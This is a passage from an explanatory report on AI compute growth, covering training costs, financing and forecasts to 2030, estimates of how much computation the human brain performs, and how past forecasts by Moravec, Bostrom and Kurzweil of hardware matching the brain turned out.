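A data centre takes less time, typically 2.1 years for a gigawatt site, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that such delays will slow spending too. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Beyond that it has to wait for data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories, so each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. If investors wait for results from one stage before paying for the next, longer projects mean slower growth. On this reasoning, the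 first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

So far, investors haven't waited to increase spending. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, while the lead-time forecast had started from growth of 2.2-fold a year. Some projects have also sped up. The same forecast expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it about two years earlier. None of these projects is large enough to test the argument about building new chip factories.

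### How long can spending keep rising?

The cost of training the largest models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*. GPT-4 cost about $40 million in hardware use and energy, which suggests a starting cost $C_0$ of about $400 million in mid-2026. World output $W$ is a little over $100 trillion a year. The time until one training run costs a share $s$ of it is

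$$t = \frac{\ln(sW/C_0)}{\ln 3.5}$$

| Share of world output | Cost of one training run | Years from mid-2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 4.4 | late 2030 |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 6.2 | late 2032 |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 8.1 | 2034 |

Starting from $1 billion would bring each date forward by only about nine months. The growth rate matters more. *AI in 2030* put it at 2.5-fold a year, which would delay the 1 percent mark to about 2035.

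Total spending will reach a limit sooner. These training costs include only the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up, but someone has to buy the whole cluster first. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If the whole industry's spending grew at that rate, it would reach a tenth of today's world output by about 2031.

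Much of the extra money will have to come from borrowing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of the biggest technology companies was on track in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations within months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's suppliers and partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips, and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the loans Broadcom backs carry 5.75 percent interest, compared with 8.5 percent for the unbacked loans.

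Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But The Information says capital has become the main bottleneck, and quotes an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that puts the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. The Anthropic deals support Epoch AI's conclusion for now, but they depend on suppliers sharing the risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom's business would suffer at the same time as lenders called on its guarantees.

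### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considered four constraints: power, chip production, data, and the delays that build up when computations must run in sequence. It concluded that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the biggest obstacles. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned a year later, predicted that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computation as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It also predicted that publicly available human-written text would run short before 2030, but that images, video and machine-generated data could make up the difference.

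The build-out has mostly kept up with these forecasts. *AI in 2030* expected the world's installed AI capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. It roughly tripled in 2025, and sales of new capacity were still growing 2.5-fold a year in late 2026. Gigawatt sites seem to be running late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted in late 2025 that five sites would probably reach a gigawatt by July 2026, but in November its dashboard still described the largest as "approaching a gigawatt", though the prediction and the dashboard may measure power differently. The forecasts of training compute are harder to check because Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

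### What happens when spending levels off

Spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Once it levels off, the computing power that companies buy each year can grow only as fast as price-performance.

The leading AI companies' computing capacity could start growing more slowly within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity keeps growing fourfold a year while the world total triples each year, they will have about 80 percent of it within five years, and the growth of the total will then limit theirs. For the total to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually. Even doubling that spending each year would raise it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030.

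The slowdown would be gradual, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already have. Suppose total capacity has been tripling every year, and then spending stops rising while price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year. If nobody scraps old chips, capacity still doubles in the first year, then grows by a factor of 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

People have predicted a slowdown before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that AI researchers would have to rely less on increasing computing power, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year since. Training runs also have room to grow, because the largest in 2025 used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity, according to *AI in 2030*. If training compute grows fivefold a year and total capacity grows 2.5-fold, a single run won't need all of that capacity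 for about five years.

A bolder reply is that spending needn't level off, because AI will make the economy grow. *AI in 2030* estimates that doubling output on half of the tasks people can do remotely would raise GDP by 6 to 10 percent. But AI that could do this would already be well on the way to general intelligence, and forecasters who use growth in computing to predict such AI can't also assume it to explain why that growth will continue. They need evidence from before it arrives, and the best they have is revenue. Anthropic's rose from an annual rate of about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Their combined revenue is still less than a tenth of what the industry spends each year on chips and data centres.

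## How much computing does a human brain do?

The question can mean how many physical events happen in the brain each second, at some chosen level of detail, or how fast a computer would have to run to do the brain's tasks equally well. The two answers can differ greatly, even for a machine that engineers understand completely. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 actually does about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less.

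That example comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for an amount of computing that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. A shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), compares this to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, there is no single number of bricks it is "equivalent" to.

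Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the job needs more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. These are personal judgements. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and the experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower figures. The estimates come from four methods, two of which Carlsmith applied in more than one way:

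| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the mechanisms | Spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from a part | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from a part | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from a part | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
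| Energy limits | 20 watts and the minimum heat per bit erased | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to modelling the mechanisms. Whatever happens inside a brain cell can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The basic sum is

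$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{operations per spike}$$

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses and that a spike reaches each one 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but spikes use too much energy for the average to be anywhere near that. In a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith cites, Lennie put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second, and found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

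In the simplest model, a spike adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to the next neuron's voltage. That is a single operation. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which one engineer budgeted 40 operations. The two ends of the range are then

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \qquad\qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}$$

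Some older estimates are high mainly because they assume faster firing. In 1998, Bostrom arrived at 10^17 by assuming 100 signals a second at each synapse. At one signal a second, the same calculation would give about 10^15.

The formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and this less obvious assumption matters more than any of these numbers. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed intervals, often every millisecond, whether or not anything has happened.

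| Assumption | Range | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 times |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 to 1 | 10 times |
| Operations per spike | 1 to 100 | 100 times |
| Updating every millisecond instead of at each spike | 1,000 updates a second instead of 0.1 to 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even with only one operation per update. Carlsmith treats the updates between spikes as an engineering inefficiency, since a silent synapse needs no calculation in the simple model. At least one large simulator already updates neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive. This saving is harder to get on a GPU, which also multiplies the zeros from silent synapses.

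The sum above also leaves out computing whether each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, but a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second. For 100 billion neurons, simple and moderately detailed models again require between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running a network whose connections never change. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Either would fit within 100 operations per spike if the rest of the model is simple. One neuroscientist told Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out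 of a cell. There are many more of these than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

The whole range could also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Carlsmith cites a study suggesting that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If a model can represent groups of neurons this way, fewer than 10^13 FLOP/s might be enough. Overall, Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

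### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided counting synapses by starting from a part of the nervous system whose job seemed clear. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on one patch of the scene, signalling an edge or some movement. In Moravec's robot vision programs, detecting either took about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at about ten frames a second, so each patch needs ten detections a second:

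$$\underbrace{10^6}_{\text{fibres}} \times \underbrace{100}_{\text{calculations}} \times \underbrace{10}_{\text{per second}} = 10^9 \text{ calculations per second}$$

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, by Moravec's figures. Rounding this up to 100,000 gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's method can scale up from the retina to the brain by measures other than weight. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the measure, the method gives from 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec defended using weight and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg, who has also estimated the brain's computing needs, preferred to count neurons. Estimates of the retina's weight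 also differ, with one source giving 0.02 grams and another 0.4.

Moravec's figure for the retina is probably too low, because the retina does more than find edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to very different levels of light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells produce. Scaled up to a million fibres, two of these networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain would then need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

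These higher figures depend heavily on how many cells share a network. One of the two networks does most of its computation on the image before it predicts anything about individual cells. It uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell in a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, but would use only about 10^7 if 2,500 cells shared it. Nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large. They may also do much more computation than the retina's task requires, because reproducing every spike is a stricter requirement than extracting the useful information from a scene.

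Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, where the brain does much of its later visual processing. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 operations per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with a person takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies this by 100, since human vision is more robust. It then assumes that the task occupies one percent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain:

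$$\frac{10^{10} \times 100}{0.001} = 10^{15} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{10} \times 100}{0.0001} = 10^{16}$$

Carlsmith admits making up the key numbers. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so it may not make sense to say that a classifier does some percentage of its work. Carlsmith compares estimating that percentage to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

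### What energy and communication suggest

The third method looks for a ceiling. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, which erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore do about 10^21 such operations a second. The digital multiplier circuits that engineers use erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the figure to about 10^19.

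This would be a firm ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if the brain did ordinary arithmetic. Reversible computing could in principle avoid most of the erasing. Carlsmith finds it more persuasive that the brain's known mechanisms use far more energy than the physical minimum. A single spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times as much heat as erasing one bit requires. Cells power themselves by splitting molecules of ATP, and the brain can split at most about 2 × 10^20 of them a second. If every useful operation takes at least one molecule, the brain can do at most that many operations a second.

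The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves about 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain moves information no faster than a V100, perhaps it computes no faster either, which would put it at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

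AI Impacts, which researches AI forecasting, estimated the brain's computing power using a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links in a large random network. If each spike at a synapse counts as one step along a link, the brain does 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. The eight supercomputers in the comparison had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second. If the brain had the same ratio, it would do 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

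Both versions assume that evolution balanced computing against communication much as chip designers do. There is little reason to expect that, and the two results differ by at least a factor of 100. Carlsmith hadn't checked either in detail and gave them little weight.

### Copying the brain in more detail

Emulating a brain may take far more computing than matching its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated how much at several levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures for running a human brain in real time:

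| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The small molecules of the cell's chemistry (the metabolome) | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The figure for spiking neurons is at the top of the range Carlsmith calculates for millisecond updates. It may be slightly low by the roadmap's own method, which gives 10^19 operations per second for 10^15 synapses, with ten operations per synapse at each step and a thousand steps a second.

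In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The computing power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. Carlsmith warns that people who attend such a workshop are unlikely to be typical.

More recent work has not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list this as a central open question in the field, and name glial cells, specific proteins and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits among the candidates. Until someone answers it, an estimate of the computing needed for emulation depends mostly on which row of the table is chosen. A machine that only has to do the brain's tasks may not need the detail in any of these rows.

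### Could a single neuron be a powerful computer?

Most of the lower estimates assume that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Real neurons receive their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce electrical spikes of their own. Two inputs can have a different effect on the same branch than on separate branches. If these differences matter to what the brain can do, a simple sum leaves out much of the computation.

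The best evidence in Carlsmith's report that matching the brain would take a lot of computing is a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one type of cortical neuron. Accurate predictions required a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculates uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

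Beniaguev and colleagues found that the simulated neuron was hard for an artificial network to imitate because some of its synapses have NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage of the receiving cell. When they removed this effect, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

Carlsmith's comparison of neuron models shows how much the choice matters:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion |
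|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model (two equations that reproduce many firing patterns) | About 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (equations for the flow of ions) | About 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

The study doesn't show that a neuron does as much computation as a seven-layer network. Predicting a system can take far more computation than the system performs, and Carlsmith gives the example of a supercomputer predicting a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one might predict equally well.

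Energy is another reason for doubt. At 2 × 10^21 operations a second, a 20-watt brain would have 10^-20 joules for each operation, barely enough to erase three bits at the physical limit. The brain's warm, noisy machinery seems very unlikely to work so close to that limit. More likely, the artificial network spends many operations imitating physical effects that occur in the cell without any computation. Anyone who wanted to imitate those effects on a digital computer would still need those operations, though.

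Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time and now Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little. Because they form a tree, each input passes along a single route to the cell body. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition costs one operation, and each threshold-like step costs ten. A simple neuron adds everything up and applies one such step:

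$$1{,}000 + 10 = 1{,}010 \text{ operations}$$

Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold-like step, and combine the results:

$$10 \times (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120 \text{ operations}$$

The second neuron can do more interesting things with 11 percent more computation. Even with as many branches as inputs, the computation would increase only about elevenfold. But this assumes that the model processes every input at every step. If synapses require computation only when a spike arrives, while branches need updating every millisecond, adding 100 branches to each neuron could multiply the total by 100. The tree argument is therefore a weaker defense of the lowest estimates than it first appears.

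Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a living cortical neuron a task their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple models are wrong. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. Carlsmith had the impression that many of the computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary.

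### Slow chemicals, glia and electrical connections

Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and slowly change how whole groups of cells behave. These chemicals clearly affect what a brain does, but some are released rarely. One estimate is that a nerve ending fires about 400 times for each packet of certain signalling molecules it releases. Modelling such rare events should take little computation compared with modelling ordinary spikes.

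Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can influence behaviour, although scientists long thought they did little except support neurons. In zebrafish, one type of glial cell keeps track of evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, and then triggers a change in behaviour. A brain model without glia could therefore get behaviour wrong. Including them may not add much computing, because the human brain has only about as many glia as neurons. If each glial cell took as much computing to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. Glia also use much less energy than neurons, about 3 percent as much per cell by one estimate, which suggests that they do less signalling.

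Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but they can pass signals continuously, so a model may have to update them at every step. With millisecond steps, they would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith guessed that they wouldn't add much, mainly because experts treat them as a minor part of the brain's information processing.

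### How brains compare with chips

At 16 bits, an H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s matches Carlsmith's central figure on its own. The Colossus 2 data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would reach about 1.5 × 10^21. The comparison depends almost entirely on the figure for the brain:

| Assumed FLOP/s for a brain | H100s needed | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | One-hundredth | 150 million |
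| 10^15 | 1 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | 100 | 15,000 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 2 million | Less than one |

Published estimates usually range from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, which is the upper half of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. If these estimates are right, a large company can already afford enough hardware to match the raw arithmetic of many brains.

Peak speeds overstate how well the chips would perform in practice. Carlsmith's central figure includes no operations for silent synapses, while an H100 reaches its peak speed only on dense arithmetic. If sparse problems slowed an H100 to one percent of its peak, as they do LineShine, it would perform only 10^13 useful operations a second, and matching a brain at 10^15 would take 100 chips.

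Memory is an even bigger obstacle. If each synapse's strength takes one byte, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the strengths would take between 1,250 and 12,500 chips. The chips would also have to send each other signals constantly, over links much slower than their own memory. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory capacity and the connections between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. A machine that does the brain's tasks in some other way might need less storage, but an estimate in FLOP/s doesn't show whether it would.

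The energy comparison also depends on the brain figure. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at peak speed each operation takes

$$\frac{700}{10^{15}} = 7 \times 10^{-13} \text{ joules}$$

If the brain's work is worth 10^15 FLOP/s, its 20 watts come to 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, which makes the brain 35 times as efficient. More generally, if its work is worth $C$ FLOP/s, its advantage over the chip is

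$$\frac{700 / 10^{15}}{20 / C} = 35 \times \frac{C}{10^{15}}$$

If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip, but if it performs 10^13, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain. The two are equal at about 3 × 10^13, which is within Carlsmith's range, so the common belief that brains compute more efficiently than chips depends on an uncertain estimate. Including memory favors the brain, because the 1,250 H100s that could hold a brain's synapses would draw 875 kilowatts at full power, about 44,000 times as much as a brain.

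The estimate of the brain's computing power also affects whether ordinary silicon can ever match the brain's energy efficiency. Any improvement within Ho and colleagues' range, from 40 to 1,000 times the efficiency of an H100, would overcome a 35-fold disadvantage. But if a brain's work is worth 10^17 FLOP/s, the disadvantage is 3,500-fold, and matching the brain's efficiency would take a different kind of chip.

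## When was hardware expected to match the brain, and was that right?

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when hardware would match it. Most used the formula for step 3, so their dates depend on the brain estimate, the doubling time and which computer they had in mind. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, about twenty years before $1,000 could buy that much speed.

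### Moravec and Bostrom

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later he had raised the brain estimate tenfold, but he also thought computers were improving faster, with performance doubling every 12 months or so. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so he still forecast brain-scale home computers before 2030.

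Moravec checked the new estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied its power to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and one-third or one three-hundredth would have been just as plausible.

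Moravec thought the $1,000 price mattered because supercomputers would soon be fast enough, but nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do.

Bostrom instead forecast the speed of the fastest supercomputer, which in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, Bostrom expected it to reach Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14, between 2004 and 2008, and a higher estimate, 10^17, between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom expected leading AI laboratories to have similar machines within another ten years. However, Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

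### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected more than steady exponential growth. He argued that technology speeds up its own development because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present.

Kurzweil put this into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to $W$, and that $W$ grows in proportion to computing power. That alone gives ordinary exponential growth. But the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, as $e^{bt}$, so

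$$\frac{dW}{dt} = a\,e^{bt}\,W \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}\,e^{bt}\right)$$

The exponent is itself growing exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

This result depends on discoveries not getting harder. Suppose they do get harder, so that the $W$ on the right of the first equation becomes $W^{1-\beta}$ for some small positive $\beta$. In the long run, $W$ then grows as $e^{bt/\beta}$, a single exponential with a fixed doubling time. We can't determine from the equations which case we are in, so the argument rests on the historical data.

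Kurzweil fitted a curve to those data. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys are

$$S = 10^{\,6 \,\times\, 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} \;-\; 11}$$

For 2023, the power of 3.4 is about 4.5, so the exponent is $6 \times 4.5 - 11 = 16$ and the result is 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. On the same curve, one cent buys a brain's worth of computing in 2037, and $1,000 buys as much as ten billion brains in 2049. A list of Kurzweil's predictions in Computerwoche gives 2020 for the first milestone, matching one brain.

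| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling time | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 18 months (implied) | $1,000 computer | By 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | About 12 months | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 12 to 18 months | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | About 12 months | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
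| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 12 months, and shrinking | $1,000 computer | 2023 |

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The supercomputer forecasts were right. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10^17 in June 2018, near the middle of Bostrom's range. Until then, the top speed had doubled about every 15 months. In the eight years from Summit to LineShine, it doubled about every 23 months, so a forecast based on a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power would have been less accurate.

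The $1,000 forecasts are harder to score because the answer depends on which prices we use. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100, a data-centre chip, at $26,000, or about 4 × 10^13 16-bit FLOP/s per $1,000. For a consumer price, I use Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card that launched at $999 in January 2025 with a peak of about 1.1 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP/s.

| What $1,000 buys | 16-bit FLOP/s at peak | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
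|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at its 2025 price | 4 × 10^13 | 0.4 times | 260 times too slow |
| GB300 | 9 × 10^13 | 0.9 times | 110 times too slow |
| RTX 5080, at its launch price | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 times | 90 times too slow |
| Google's TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 2.3 × 10^14 | 2.3 times | 44 times too slow |

Moravec's forecast has held up well, and it looks even better after adjusting for inflation, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today. An ordinary home computer, at roughly 5 trillion FLOP/s, is twenty times slower than he forecast, but one with a good gaming card reached the forecast speed on schedule. Gaming cards reach their peak speeds only on the dense arithmetic they specialise in, though Moravec rated Deep Blue's specialised chips in much the same way.

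Moravec was wrong about memory. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so he expected a brain-scale machine to have 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less. Bostrom relied on the same ratio to argue that speed would be the bottleneck and that forecasters could largely ignore memory.

Kurzweil's forecast missed by a factor of roughly 40 to 260. At 49 percent growth a year, $1,000 worth of H100-class computing would reach 10^16 FLOP/s around 2039. His higher brain estimate explains part of the gap with Moravec, but his curve was also too steep. It gives about 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and 5 × 10^16 in 2025. Growth from that 2000 figure to what $1,000 worth of H100 computing delivered in 2025 works out to about 47 percent a year. That is close to the postwar average, so growth continued exponentially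 but without the acceleration that Kurzweil's law predicts.

The physicist Theodore Modis had argued in 2006 that Kurzweil was mistaking the early part of S-curves for endless exponentials. In the standard S-curve, a quantity $N$ grows towards a ceiling $M$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right)$$

When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90 percent of what it was at the start. The data up to that point look almost exactly exponential, so it is very hard to estimate the ceiling from them.

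Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but replied that a new technology takes over when the old one runs out. Moravec argued similarly, noting that engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were near their limits, but research laboratories already had solutions. Since then clock speeds have levelled off, as Modis would expect, while parallel and specialised chips have kept price-performance growing, as Kurzweil would expect. But new technologies can't be counted on to arrive on schedule. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over within about a decade, and they never did.

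Others thought the estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2015 that Kurzweil relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and left out newer evidence about spikes in dendrites. Dettmers put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s, called this a lower bound, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

Dettmers's estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the average neuron fires about 200 times a second, at least 200 times the rate Carlsmith later used. Although the estimate is 100,000 times higher than Kurzweil's, hardware did not need the rest of the century to match it. Colossus 2 passed it at peak speed only eleven years later, because companies had become willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on one site.

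### Did intelligence follow?

Machines passed the lower brain estimates without becoming intelligent. When Blue Gene/L overtook Moravec's estimate in 2005, Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. There was no such breakthrough when Summit passed 10^17 operations per second either.

None of the three forecasters had promised that machines would match human abilities as soon as the hardware matched the brain. Bostrom made a case for superintelligence by 2033, but in 2008 put the probability below 50 percent. Moravec compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048. AI has become much better at mathematics than at physical work, though fluent conversation came earlier than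 this picture suggests. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and that people will merge with it by 2045. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

Computerwoche's list included the prediction that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has yet simulated one faithfully.

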